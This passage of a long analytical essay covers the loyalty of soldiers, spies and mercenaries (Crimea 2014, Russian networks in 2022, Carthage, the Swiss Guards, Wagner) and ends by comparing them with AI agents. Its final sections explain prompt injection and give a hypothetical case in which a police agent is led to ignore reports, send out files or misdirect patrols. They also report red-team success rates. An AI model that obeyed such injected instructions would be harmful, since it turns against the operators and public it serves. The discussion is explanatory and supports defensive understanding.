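About 9,500 military personnel therefore never arrived on the mainland, but many of them may not have joined the Russian forces. Some left the service and stayed at home. The navy's commander later said that 75 per cent of naval personnel had defected, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Defence Ministry*, but he seems to have counted everyone who stayed as a defector. Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said that 8,000 had stayed and applied to join the Russian army, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says All Ukrainian Servicemen Left Crimea* (2014). He had good reason to inflate the number, but it is compatible with the Ukrainian count and with a 2015 statement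 by Ukraine's General Staff that most of those who stayed had signed Russian contracts.

Many of these people lived in Crimea, so staying loyal meant leaving home. The Moscow Times' *With Russia Controlling Crimea, Ukrainian Army Allegiances Waver* (2014) describes Ivan Marchenko, a serviceman on a train to the mainland whose wife was divorcing him for obeying the order to withdraw. Two of the men sharing his berth had also split from wives who wanted to stay in Sevastopol. Ukrainian servicemen often knew the Russians surrounding them. The marines at Feodosia had trained with the Black Sea Fleet and marched beside its men in a parade the previous May. Kyiv Post's *The last Ukrainian flag flying* reports that about 300 of the original 500 marines held out into March, and that about half of those intended to stay in the Ukrainian forces. A week later, only about 50 went to the mainland.

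Pay also gave Ukrainian servicemen a reason to change sides. Russia had raised its military salaries in 2012, which left them visibly poorer than the Russians stationed nearby. Those who changed sides also expected good pensions and living conditions. UNIAN's *Fate of Crimea traitors* reports that they received neither, and that Russia later posted many of them to distant regions. UNIAN is unsympathetic to the men, as its headline shows, but the complaint is plausible because they had no bargaining power once they had signed.

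The men also had no orders to fight. In February 2014 eleven Russian attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft carrying special forces crossed into Ukrainian airspace, and Ukraine's air defences let them through. General Viktor Muzhenko, who took over the General Staff later that year, told researchers that its leaders at the time had refused to give the order to fire. He was blaming his predecessors, though the aircraft did land. The new commander of the Ukrainian navy, Admiral Denis Berezovsky, went over to Russia on the second day after his appointment. *With Crimea Secure, Russia's Focus Shifts to Ukrainian Mainland* reported in March that Shoigu had given him a new post by the 24th of that month.

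None of this shows how many officers Russia had recruited beforehand. A sailor with a flat in Sevastopol, a Russian wage on offer and no orders could have changed sides without any earlier contact with Russian intelligence. Prior recruitment is a more likely explanation at the top, where a few people could withhold an order from everyone else. The SBU says Yanukovych's last defence minister and his SBU chief both now work with Russian intelligence, but it has not publicly established when that began.

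### The networks Russia built for 2022

Eight years later, Russian planners hoped to repeat this success across the whole country. Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2023) reconstruct the preparations in *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from the British defence institute RUSI. They interviewed Ukrainian intelligence and security officials, read captured Russian documents, and checked many of their conclusions with agencies outside Ukraine. Much of what they report about individuals is still only alleged.

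In July 2021 the FSB appears to have received orders to plan an occupation of Ukraine. It expanded its Ukraine section from about two dozen staff to over 200, with a team for each region. The staff worked out whom the Russian services already had in Ukraine and what each could do on the day of the invasion. They recruited few agents themselves. That autumn agents across Ukraine began taking short holidays in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where their handlers gave them instructions.

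Russian services prefer to recruit a few senior people who then run networks of their own. A general or a member of parliament can ask favours of subordinates and clients, who will assume they are helping a Ukrainian official. The network grows quickly with few risky meetings, and many of its members have never agreed to work for Russia.

Andriy Derkach, a member of parliament who had graduated from the Russian security service's academy in Moscow, was allegedly one of these senior agents. The SBU accuses him of taking $3–4 million a month from the GRU, Russian military intelligence, to set up private security firms that would guide Russian troops into several towns and help control those towns. Oleg Kulinich, an SBU general, had once been Derkach's deputy at the state nuclear company. Prosecutors accuse Kulinich of passing on state secrets, recruiting colleagues and suppressing intelligence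 about the coming attack from Crimea.

Kulinich also allegedly helped Andriy Naumov become head of the SBU department that investigates the service's own officers. That post would have been especially valuable to Russia, because its holder can protect other agents from discovery. Naumov left Ukraine hours before the invasion. In June 2022, Serbian police arrested him at the border in a car carrying about $125,000, €608,000 and two emeralds. The money could equally have come from years of working for Russia or from ordinary corruption.

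### The plan for Kyiv

Russia planned to occupy Kyiv within 72 hours. Local agents would guide special forces to Ukraine's leaders, whom Russia probably meant to put on trial. Other troops would seize parliament, the central bank and the utilities. Viktor Medvedchuk and other pro-Russian politicians would then start a peace movement and pass resolutions calling for surrender, while members of the network took over local government. Reuters' 2022 investigation *How Russia spread a secret web of agents across Ukraine* reports that planners had picked Oleg Tsaryov, a former member of parliament who owned hotels in Crimea, to lead an interim government. Tsaryov says the account has little to do with reality, and Medvedchuk denies treason.

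Until the troops arrived, most agents had a much easier task. Mid-level officials would stop answering messages or leave their posts, so that orders from Kyiv no longer reached the units. Others, speaking as fellow Ukrainians and never mentioning Russia, would tell local commanders that they were outnumbered and could save Ukrainian lives by holding back. Even after years of recruitment, the plan relied mainly on neutralising Ukrainian units, and only for about three days. A few recruited officials would be enough if the units believed them.

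### What the agents delivered

Watling and colleagues report that many of the officials did fall silent. The former interior minister Denys Monastyrskyi said Russian forces seemed to know where Ukrainian units were before the invasion began. In the south, isolated garrisons gave way much as the planners had hoped. However, Ukraine's air defences there were also older and harder to move, and Russia destroyed many of them at the start.

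The clearest success was at the Chornobyl nuclear plant, on the shortest road from Belarus to Kyiv, where 169 national guardsmen surrendered in under two hours without a fight. According to Watling and colleagues, the guards asked the plant's head of security, Valentin Viter, for instructions, and he advised them to give up. But according to Reuters, Viter was at home in Kyiv, officially on sick leave, and phoned the guards' commander to tell him "Spare your people." He had no authority over the unit, and Reuters could not establish whether the commander acted on his words. His lawyer says that he never discussed surrender, and by July 2022 investigators had not linked him to Russian intelligence. Guards facing an armoured column at a nuclear site might well have surrendered without anyone's advice.

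The network also did damage by making Ukrainians suspect each other. In early March 2022 Denys Kirieiev, a member of Ukraine's negotiating team, died in Kyiv. An adviser to the government said that SBU officers had shot him while trying to arrest him as a Russian spy. Ukrainian military intelligence said he was one of its own officers and had died a hero.

### Why most of the plan failed

The planners had assumed that a political crisis would precede the invasion. They expected President Volodymyr Zelensky to give up on NATO membership under pressure, setting off angry protests that paid provocateurs would turn violent. He did not give it up, and Western governments meanwhile passed Ukraine the names of people involved and published parts of the scheme. Senior Russian intelligence officials recommended waiting until the summer, but Moscow went ahead.

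The invasion then changed the incentives for everyone in the network. A policeman who had sold information to a Ukrainian official for a little money could now see that it might guide tanks into his own city. A smuggler who had carried parcels for the FSB now had family under bombardment. The Russian army also failed to arrive, and the FSB could not direct its unwitting helpers in places it did not control.

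The inequality from the first section can show how much this matters, with two changes. The invader can deliver his reward *B* only if he wins, and the government can punish the agent only if it survives. So the agent stays loyal as long as

*pW* + *V* > (1 − *p*)*B* − *pqF*

where *p* is again the government's chance of survival as he sees it. Suppose that his career under the present government (*W*) is worth ten years' pay to him, the post that Russia has promised (*B*) is worth twenty, the punishment he can expect if the government survives (*qF*) is worth five, and he places no value on serving for its own sake (*V*). He will help the invader if he thinks the government has a 50 per cent chance, and stay loyal if he thinks it has 65 per cent. The switch comes at 57 per cent. If the shelling of his home town makes serving his country worth five years' pay to him, it comes at 43 per cent.

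An agent could therefore have meant everything he promised in 2021 and still been useless on the second day of the war. He also lost little by waiting, since he could come forward once Russian troops had taken his town. Watling and colleagues think many would have done so if the army had reached its objectives. In the areas it did occupy, Russia found enough collaborators to keep control.

An intelligence service has the same trouble observing its paid agents as a ruler has observing his police. Four people with knowledge of the Russian preparations told Reuters that the Kremlin's proxies had overstated their influence for years. One of them, a man close to the separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine, called the proxies "clowns" who told Moscow what it wanted to hear because otherwise they would not get paid. Former Ukrainian officials living in Moscow also had a clear motive to encourage the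 invasion, because they could hardly return home without one.

The handlers then made the reports worse. Watling and colleagues found that Russian officers habitually exaggerated their successes to their superiors and hid their weaknesses. According to Riehle, the FSB also sponsored an opinion poll a few weeks before the invasion, in which only 27 per cent of the Ukrainians surveyed trusted the president's office, but 68 per cent trusted the army. He thinks the low trust in the president's office probably fed the belief that Ukrainians would welcome the Russians. The FSB seems to have missed that people who distrust their president may still fight an invader.

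### What survived

The failure in Kyiv did not destroy the network. Watling and colleagues found a year later that many of the couriers, smugglers and informants beneath the senior agents were still working and steadily supplying Russian forces with intelligence. They reported the positions of Ukrainian troops and the damage from strikes on power stations, often by messaging handlers elsewhere in Europe on ordinary encrypted apps. Few attempted sabotage, which is much more dangerous than walking past a barracks and sending a text. An agent who doubts that Russia will win can still send such reports for the money.

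Russia made poor use of the reports it received. The GRU's targeting centre took about a day to process them, and the units that fired the missiles often took at least another day. Some strikes hit buildings that the Ukrainian military had left years before.

The number of agents is very uncertain. The SBU claimed in January 2023 to have exposed over 600 since the invasion, and by November 2023 prosecutors listed more than 2,800 treason cases. These figures include people who began helping Russia only after the invasion. They also depend on how hard the SBU was looking, and it was under pressure to show results after Zelensky suspended its chief in July 2022 over the number of suspected traitors on the chief's staff. The counts would also miss any agent who did nothing in 2022 and has done nothing since.

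### Recruited sources in 2025 and 2026

On 3 January 2026 American special forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The CIA had recruited someone inside his government who reported his location, according to L'Orient Today's *CIA source within the Venezuelan government helped locate Maduro* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. This is the best-documented recent case of recruitment before an attack, but it falls short of the Russian plan for Kyiv. The reports do not identify the source as a military officer. CBS News, in a story carried by WGAU, could not determine when the source was recruited, and noted that the United States was offering $50 million for information leading to Maduro's arrest. The source was also one of many. In September the CIA's deputy director gave its cyber operatives much of the credit for finding Maduro, according to Defense One's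 *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026).

No one had persuaded all of Maduro's forces to stand aside. The Americans suppressed the air defences, but their helicopters still came under fire as they approached his compound, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). The public evidence supports only the claim that one source passed on information.

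Recent Ukrainian cases involve people of much lower rank than Kulinich. In March 2026 the SBU said it had arrested a drone operator who was trying to find out when a corps commander would visit his unit, so that Russia could bomb the place. UNN's *SBU: Russian agent detained* says Russian intelligence had recruited him through his ex-wife, who lives in occupied territory. *Preparing assassinations of units commanders of the National Guard* describes another case that year, in which prosecutors accused a police officer of monitoring official databases for a group that planned to murder Ukrainian commanders. Both accounts come from the authorities that made the arrests, and both plots failed. Successful agents are much less likely to appear in such announcements.

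Ukraine also runs agents in Russia and has the same difficulty checking on them. In October 2026 its military intelligence service confirmed to the BBC that two Russians who had described spying on generals and air bases worked for it. But UA.News' *Ukraine’s Defense Intelligence confirms work with two Russians* reports that the service said it could not know every detail of what they did.

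## Mercenaries and foreign troops who serve for pay

Many of the Ukrainian servicemen who stayed in Crimea in 2014 had homes and wives there. A ruler who fears that such ties will weaken his soldiers' loyalty can hire men without them. A mercenary, in the usual sense, is a soldier who fights for a foreign state for money.

Rulers have hired foreign troops for over four thousand years. Sargon of Akkad, who ruled in Mesopotamia from about 2334 BC, kept foreigners in his standing guard. The historian Devereaux (2026), in *Collections*, suggests that Sargon, like many later kings, did this because foreign guards had no political connections of their own and so depended on the king for their position. Rulers also hired foreigners for their skills, as the Persians did with Greek heavy infantry.

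The inequality from the first section needs one more term to show the trade-off. Let *L* be what it costs an enforcer to act against people he knows or identifies with. He stays loyal as long as

*pW* + *V* − *L* > *B* − *qF*

Suppose a local soldier and a foreign one each value what they can expect from the ruler (*pW*) at four years' pay. The local soldier values serving for its own sake (*V*) at another three, and the foreigner at nothing. To buy either one, a rival king must make up for the expected punishment and add more than seven years' pay for the local soldier or more than four for the foreigner. If the threat is instead a crowd of the local soldier's neighbours, and he would give up five years' pay to avoid acting against them, his price falls to two while the foreigner's stays at four. With these made-up figures, the foreigner is a safer guard against the ruler's own people but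 easier for a rival with money to buy.

### Arrears, rival employers and captains

The clearest evidence of how mercenaries were paid comes from the Greeks. Devereaux describes two kinds of pay: maintenance, worth two or three obols a day and paid in instalments during the campaign so that the men could eat, and wages, usually six obols (one drachma) a day, paid at the end of a pay period or of the whole campaign. Until then, the employer held back between two-thirds and three-quarters of what each man earned. An employer who kept 8,000 men in the field for 300 days before paying their wages would owe them 2.4 million drachmas.

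This arrangement spared the army from carrying chests of silver and gave the men a reason to stay, since a deserter lost his back pay. In the inequality, arrears are part of *W*. They keep a soldier in service only while he expects to receive them. Once he doesn't, he may try to collect the debt by force. Devereaux says that when an employer could not pay, his mercenaries normally mutinied or deserted. Some kings paid in land instead, which also obliged the settlers and their descendants to serve in later wars. But a settler with a farm soon forms ties with his neighbours, and so loses some of the detachment from local people that the king hired him for.

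Employers also competed for the same men. Devereaux estimates that after 404 BC the Greek world could supply only about 10,000 to 15,000 mercenaries at a time. Kings therefore asked friendly cities to admit their recruiters and shut out those of their enemies. In about 380 BC the Egyptians hired the Athenian general Chabrias to command a force against Persia. The Persians sent envoys to ask Athens to recall him and send them another general. They did not try to outbid the Egyptians for him.

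Mercenaries usually served under the captain who had recruited them, and he dealt with the employer. In 401 BC Cyrus the Younger, a Persian prince, wanted Greek troops to help him seize the throne. He sent money to several well-connected Greeks, who raised separate detachments so that nobody would notice an army forming. One of them, the Spartan exile Clearchus, pretended that his men were for a war in Thrace. Such a captain could decide whom his soldiers fought for, and they might find out only on the march.

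### Machiavelli's argument

In *The Prince*, written in about 1513, Machiavelli calls mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He had watched French and Spanish armies overrun an Italy whose states had relied on hired captains for generations. He argues that the wage is enough to make a man enlist but too little to make him die for his employer, so mercenaries are happy to serve in peacetime and run away in war.

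Machiavelli then argues that an incompetent mercenary captain will lose the war, while a capable one will seek power for himself, either by turning on his employer or by attacking others against the employer's wishes. Milan hired Francesco Sforza to fight Venice, but after beating the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, he allied with them against Milan. Venice's own captain, Carmagnola, was a fine general who seemed to have lost interest in winning. The Venetians no longer expected victories under him but were afraid to dismiss him, so they killed him.

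Machiavelli considers the objection that anyone with an army, mercenary or not, might behave like this. He replies that a prince can command his own troops in person. A republic can send a citizen to lead its troops, recall him if he does badly, and use the law to keep him within his orders if he does well.

Machiavelli thinks *auxiliaries*, troops whom another ruler lends, are even worse than mercenaries. Mercenaries come from many places and serve under a commander their employer chose, so they need time to unite against their employer. Auxiliaries arrive united and already obey someone else. If they lose, the prince who called them in loses too, and if they win, he is their prisoner. *The Prince* concludes that cowardice is the greater danger in mercenaries and courage is the greater danger in auxiliaries. Machiavelli recommends that a prince raise an army of his own subjects, citizens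 or dependents instead.

Machiavelli's argument about captains is stronger than the evidence he gives for it. Venice and Florence had both expanded with hired armies whose captains never seized power, which he attributes to luck in Florence's case and to Venice's small territory and great reputation. He says the loyalty of John Hawkwood, an English captain in Florentine service, "cannot be proved" because Hawkwood never won a decisive victory. By that standard, hardly any captain could count against the theory. Machiavelli also mentions but does not develop a safeguard. Sforza always had a rival company, the followers of Braccio, against him, and the two watched each other.

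### Carthage after 241 BC

Machiavelli's main ancient example is Carthage, the North African power that lost a 23-year war with Rome in 241 BC. Its army in Sicily, about 20,000 men, came home expecting several years' back pay. Gesco, the officer in charge of the evacuation, sent them in small groups so that Carthage could pay each group and send it away before the next arrived. The nearly bankrupt government instead kept them together, hoping to persuade them to accept less. When the men became disorderly, it gave them a gold coin each and moved them to the town of Sicca. It also made them take their families and belongings, which it could have kept as security.

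A Carthaginian general at Sicca asked the mercenaries to give up part of their wages. Carthage had recruited men of many nationalities, which made it harder for them to unite but also meant that no general could address them all. Their officers translated his words, and some did so wrongly, perhaps on purpose. The army marched to Tunis, close to the capital, and the frightened government agreed to pay in full. The men then demanded compensation for dead horses and missed grain rations.

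Fenton, in *Mercenaries as Laborers*, asks whether all this amounted to a labour dispute and strike. The timeline supports the comparison for the first few months. Talks began in the summer of 241, the army moved to Tunis in October, and it seized Gesco only in November, after he had come with money and begun paying the men. Carthage had ample warning and several chances to settle.

Two soldiers had reasons to prevent a settlement. Spendius, an escaped Roman slave, faced torture and death if his master recovered him. Mathos, a Libyan, expected Carthage to punish him for his part in the unrest. He told the other Libyans, who were still unpaid and lived under Carthaginian rule, that Carthage would take revenge on them once the foreigners had taken their money and gone home.

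Carthage had taken half the Libyans' crops during the war and doubled the taxes on their towns. Most of the towns now joined the revolt, and some 70,000 Libyans are said to have taken up arms. Women gave their jewellery, and Mathos and Spendius could then pay the mutineers the arrears Carthage owed them. The mutineers, now paid by the Libyans instead of Carthage, fought their former employer for about three years. In the terms used for Afghanistan and Ukraine, outsiders and mutineers had together redirected an army.

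The case is weaker evidence against foreign troops than Machiavelli thought. Devereaux explains that the Greek historian Polybius, the main source for the war, used a word that can mean either "mercenary" or just "wage-earning". Most of the infantry were North Africans whom Carthage had conscripted from its own subject communities. They had the local ties that rulers hire foreigners to avoid, and those ties helped turn a pay dispute into a rebellion.

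Not all hired soldiers deserted. Carthage paid its few remaining troops in Sicily what it owed them and used them against the rebels, along with newly hired mercenaries and its own citizens. The general Hamilcar Barca also won over Naravas, a Numidian noble with about 2,000 men, by promising his daughter in marriage if Naravas stayed loyal. Hamilcar let captured rebels join his army or go free. The rebel leaders feared that others would accept the same offer, so they tortured and killed Gesco and about 700 other prisoners, after which their followers could hardly expect a pardon. The garrison in Sardinia also mutinied, and the force that Carthage sent to suppress it changed sides on arrival.

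### The Swiss Guards in 1792

The Swiss Guards of the French kings came much closer to what a ruler hopes for when hiring foreigners. According to Infoplease's *Swiss Guards*, Swiss authorities supplied these troops to foreign powers by treaty in return for money, and the men were not volunteers. France paid for their service, but their home governments had promised it, so by Machiavelli's definitions they were partly auxiliaries, the kind of troops he distrusted most. At Pavia in 1525, the king's personal Swiss guard died before the enemy captured him.

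On 10 August 1792 revolutionaries attacked the Tuileries Palace in Paris, where Louis XVI was living. CHNM's *10 August 1792*, which describes a print of the attack, says that many of the defending troops defected. When the gunners left, the king and his family fled to the nearby legislature. The Swiss troops kept fighting. CHNM puts their dead at about 600 and the attackers' at about twice that. The commander of the Swiss troops in France, who was ill that day, later counted about 300 Swiss dead at the palace. Other estimates of the attackers' losses are also far lower than CHNM's. Some of the Swiss died afterwards of wounds or in the prison massacres of September, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts of Swiss dead.

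No outsider won over the Swiss that day, while the crowd had neutralised or won over many of the French defenders. The term *L* would predict this difference. But once the shooting began, the Swiss could not safely change sides in their red coats, and the crowd killed about sixty of its Swiss prisoners. Their resistance is therefore weaker evidence of their devotion to the king than the later monuments to them imply.

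The king himself stopped them with a written order to lay down their arms and return to barracks. Their officers did not obey at once, because doing so under fire meant almost certain death. As ammunition ran out, the Swiss withdrew through the gardens, where the attackers killed many of them. Up to 350 of the surviving Swiss later enlisted for pay in the revolutionary army of the government that had replaced the king.

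### The Foreign Legion in 1961

The French Foreign Legion recruits foreigners as ordinary soldiers under mostly French officers. In April 1961 four retired French generals tried to seize power in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. On the night of 21 April the Legion's 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment took the main government buildings for the generals. Its acting commander, Major Hélie Denoix de Saint Marc, had agreed to join the plot.

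The French state was paying the legionnaires and owed them no back pay. The plotters gained control of the regiment by winning over its officers, who believed that leaving Algeria would betray the people there who had sided with France. Most of the men probably just followed orders. The Legion encouraged them to regard it as their country, as its motto says, so any loyalty they felt to France depended largely on those officers.

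De Gaulle broadcast an order to disobey the plotters, and many French conscripts, who expected to go home within months, took his side. The putsch collapsed after about four days. Foreign soldiers are harder for a crowd to persuade, and in Algiers they may have been harder for the president to persuade too. The evidence is mixed, because other Legion units stayed out of the putsch and two parachute regiments of the regular army joined it. The government disbanded those two along with the 1st Foreign Parachute Regiment.

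### Wagner in 2023

Most fighters in the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, were Russians, and many came straight from prison. Its mutiny is therefore weak evidence about foreign troops, but strong evidence about mercenary commanders. President Vladimir Putin said afterwards that the state had fully funded the group, including about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. Yevgeny Prigozhin had recruited the men, and they received this money through his organisation. His fighters had captured the city of Bakhmut shortly before the mutiny.

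In June 2023 the defence ministry told all such formations to sign contracts with it by 1 July. Signing would have given the ministry control of Wagner's payroll and left Prigozhin without an army. He refused. On 23 June he accused the ministry of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his men held the headquarters of Russia's southern forces in Rostov-on-Don. A Wagner column drove towards Moscow and shot down several military aircraft. Few regular units tried to stop it, and hardly any joined it.

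Prigozhin ended the mutiny later that day by ordering his men to turn back, reportedly about 200 kilometres from the capital. The president of Belarus had brokered a deal under which the authorities would drop the charges, and Prigozhin's men could sign with the ministry, go home or move to Belarus. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. For one day, a mercenary captain had turned an armed force against the commanders of the state that paid for it, much as Machiavelli warned.

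### From hired soldiers to machines

A machine enforcer is even better insulated from the population than a Swiss guardsman, but it has no attachment to the ruler either, so its reliability depends almost entirely on who controls it. Control of its cryptographic keys is similar to Prigozhin's control of the payroll, and a supplier who can withdraw service has some of the power that Athens had over Chabrias. In Machiavelli's terms, a fleet that someone other than the ruler can command looks more like an auxiliary army than a band of mercenaries, because all its members obey the same master from the start and he does not need time to unite them.

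Unlike machines, mercenaries decide for themselves whether to fight. Carthage's mercenaries haggled for months before they fought, and Prigozhin stopped when he apparently decided that a deal was better than going on. A machine has no stake in who wins, so a ruler who is clearly losing can keep his machines long after mercenaries would have left. An intruder who controls the machines gains the same advantage, and does not have to pay them, whereas Mathos and Spendius needed Libyan money to keep their army together.

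A ruler can win back a mercenary by paying arrears or offering a pardon, but he can regain a compromised machine only by recovering its controls. A ruler who relies on machines also loses the delay that human judgement sometimes provides, as when the Swiss officers, under fire, held back the king's order.

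## Appeals to soldiers and hostile prompts to AI agents

Some soldiers stop serving a ruler in response to an appeal, without being paid or hired away. In the inequality used so far, such an appeal adds little to *B*, the outsider's offer. It lowers the value the soldier puts on serving (*V*), increases the loss he suffers by acting against people he identifies with (*L*), or changes how likely he thinks the ruler is to survive (*p*). Words alone can also change what a language model does, though none of these terms applies to it.

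### Fraternization in Cairo

*Fraternization* is friendly contact between soldiers and the people they have come to control. It was well documented during the 2011 uprising against Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. In the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt protesters tend to put faith in army* (2011), a protester called Ahmed describes asking his cousin, a soldier, whether the army had orders to attack. The cousin replied that he could not harm his own family. Crowds parted to let the tanks through and offered the crews food and water.

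*The army and the people are one hand!* describes a much rougher start. On the night of 28 January, after protesters had beaten back the riot police, a column of army vehicles entered Tahrir Square. Many in the crowd thought it had come to help the police, so they stoned the vehicles, set some alight with petrol, dragged soldiers out and beat them, and took over a tank. Minutes later the same people were chanting that the army and the people were one hand, sharing food with the soldiers and posing for photographs. Ketchley thinks the chant began as a way to avoid a fight that neither side wanted. Several protesters later told him that they had still been afraid of the army.

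Over the next two weeks people climbed onto the tanks, painted them with slogans against Mubarak and slept in their tracks. This put physical as well as emotional pressure on the crews, who could not drive off without crushing someone. By 6 February the army had effectively lost the use of its vehicles in the square. A few soldiers intervened. On 2 February an officer fired his pistol into the air to drive back Mubarak's supporters, and the crowd embraced him. Elsewhere around the square that day, soldiers watched from their vehicles while Mubarak's supporters attacked.

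Protesters rarely managed any of this with the riot police, who kept them at a distance with tear gas and shotguns. One exception was a group of about twenty police who had run out of ammunition and lost contact with their line. The crowd hugged them and escorted them to safety. Such appeals depend on getting close, so protesters mostly can't make them to a pilot or a drone operator.

It is hard to say how much the embraces mattered, because the evidence is mainly video, photographs and interviews with protesters, and shows little about the generals' thinking. The generals announced on 31 January that they would not use force, and took power when Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Nepstad (2016) uses Egypt to illustrate the risk that an army will take over a movement's power and credibility. Ketchley's *Egypt in a Time of Revolution* describes how the goodwill had also ended by November, when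 soldiers and police faced stone-throwing protesters near the same square and the security forces fired tear gas and birdshot.

### How much defection helps a campaign

The best-known estimate of how defections relate to a campaign's success comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. They report that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when this happened.

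The 46-fold figure compares odds, not probabilities. Leaving partial successes aside, if a campaign without defections has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, its odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 5 to 1, or an 84 per cent chance of success with defections. The estimate is probably imprecise, because it comes from a model with nine explanatory variables and only 94 nonviolent campaigns. Defection made no significant difference among violent campaigns, and nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without defections.

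A more serious problem is reverse causation. Soldiers may abandon a government because they can see that it is falling. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections at any time up to the end of a campaign, so an army that changed sides on the last day counts the same as one that refused its first order to shoot. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality because it does not account for the order of events. According to the Peace Science Digest's summary of Dworschak's *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, security forces decide whether to defect partly based on who they think will win. Nepstad writes that troops are unlikely to defect if they think the state will last, for example because foreign troops have arrived to support it.

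A large crowd could also cause both the defections and the victory. Garrido and Roncken (2020) cite an estimate that the largest nonviolent campaigns were 60 per cent more likely to produce defections. All of these effects probably operate together, as in the cascade of Afghan surrenders, and the figure of 46 combines them.

It is also unclear whether unarmed crowds turn more soldiers than armed rebels do. Stephan and Chenoweth found no significant difference, though they had expected unarmed crowds to turn more because a soldier has less to fear from people who are not shooting at him. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård 2016) said nonviolent tactics were much more likely to cause defection. Dahl and Gates were more cautious in a later paper with Rivera Celestino. That paper, *Disaggregating Defection* (2025), calls the evidence limited and mixed, partly because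 earlier studies grouped different kinds of disloyalty together. In a talk, Dahl reported that security forces facing nonviolent campaigns are more likely to shirk, declare support for the campaign or quit, while desertion and side-switching are more common when the campaign is violent. If so, unarmed crowds mostly neutralise enforcers, and redirecting them more often requires an armed movement they can join.

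The wider research is now in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data behind the book-length version, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011). They say the book misreported some results and that others do not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August working paper with Stephan that calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is about whether nonviolent campaigns win more often, so it bears only indirectly on defection, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact figure of 46.

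### Leaflets, safe-conduct passes and a hotline

An army that wants enemy soldiers to surrender usually cannot approach them in person, so it sends messages. In the Second World War, the Western Allies dropped huge numbers of safe-conduct passes on German troops. Each pass carried General Eisenhower's signature and an instruction in English for Allied soldiers to treat the bearer well. The pass was meant for the captors as much as for the surrendering soldier, who had good reason to fear that they would shoot him.

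The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz concluded in 1948 from interviews with German prisoners that most German soldiers fought on out of loyalty to the small group of men around them, and that political propaganda had little effect while that group held together. Once it broke up and the men were hungry or cut off, practical information about how to surrender became useful to them.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition dropped about 29 million leaflets on Iraqi forces and took nearly 87,000 prisoners. According to the American military's own figures, 98 per cent of the prisoners had seen a leaflet, 88 per cent believed it, and 70 per cent said it influenced their decision to surrender. But the prisoners were answering their captors, and weeks of bombing would have led many to surrender anyway. The bombing also made the leaflets believable, because some had correctly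 warned a particular unit that aircraft would bomb it the next day.

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project began in September 2022. A Russian soldier or a relative contacts the project by telephone or messaging app, and staff tell the soldier how and where to surrender. In some cases a drone guides him to the Ukrainian lines. The project offers him treatment under the Geneva Conventions and a choice between a prisoner exchange and staying in Ukraine. Within days of the project's launch, Russia made voluntary surrender punishable by up to ten years in prison.

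By early 2024 the project had reported about 260 completed surrenders from tens of thousands of enquiries, or at most one or two per hundred. Some callers were presumably curious, worried about a son or working for Russian intelligence. Others may have wanted to surrender but been unable to get past their own side's mines and guns. Nobody outside the Ukrainian government has verified the count, and Ukraine has an interest in making Russian commanders suspicious of their men. Even if the count is accurate, 260 is a small share of the thousands of Russians Ukraine has captured. The Taliban's phone calls got far more men to surrender because the callers had already surrounded the men's posts.

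### Why a language model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model receives its whole prompt, including fetched documents, as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words converted to numbers. Markers separate the operator's instructions from the rest, and developers train the model to give those instructions priority. This training makes the model more likely to obey the operator but does not guarantee it. The same weights process every token, and no separate mechanism stops the model from obeying a sentence in an email as if it were an order.

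Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that no such separation exists inside a language model and that prompt injection may never go away completely.

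Hostile prompts are more dangerous when the model controls tools. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that runs in a loop. The model produces text, and the program treats some of that text as requests to use tools, for example to search files or send a message. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model then produces its next step. If a result contains a hostile instruction and the model follows it, the program carries out the model's next request like any other.

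Suppose a police force uses an AI agent to read tip-offs from the public, look up names in police files and assign patrols. Anyone could send a tip-off containing a hostile prompt. If the agent followed the prompt, it could ignore certain reports, send the contents of a file to an outside address or direct a patrol to the wrong street. These outcomes correspond to neutralising a human enforcer, turning one into an informer and redirecting one. The force can limit the damage by denying the agent outside email or having an officer approve each patrol, but the agent then saves the force less work.

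A jailbreak requires more access than prompt injection, because the attacker must be the model's user. For a system inside a ministry, the attacker needs an insider, a stolen password or a captured device. Prompt injection only requires the attacker to place text where the model will read it, and reading such text is often part of the system's purpose.

### How often the attacks work

In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules in 44 realistic scenarios, such as shopping or handling medical records. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3 per cent. No agent resisted every attack, and many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others.

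A low average success rate offers little protection when an attacker can keep trying. Three tests measured the effect of repeated attempts directly. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported on an agent, built on Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had to complete office tasks while reading material containing hostile instructions. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for attacks drawn from Gray Swan's competition. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

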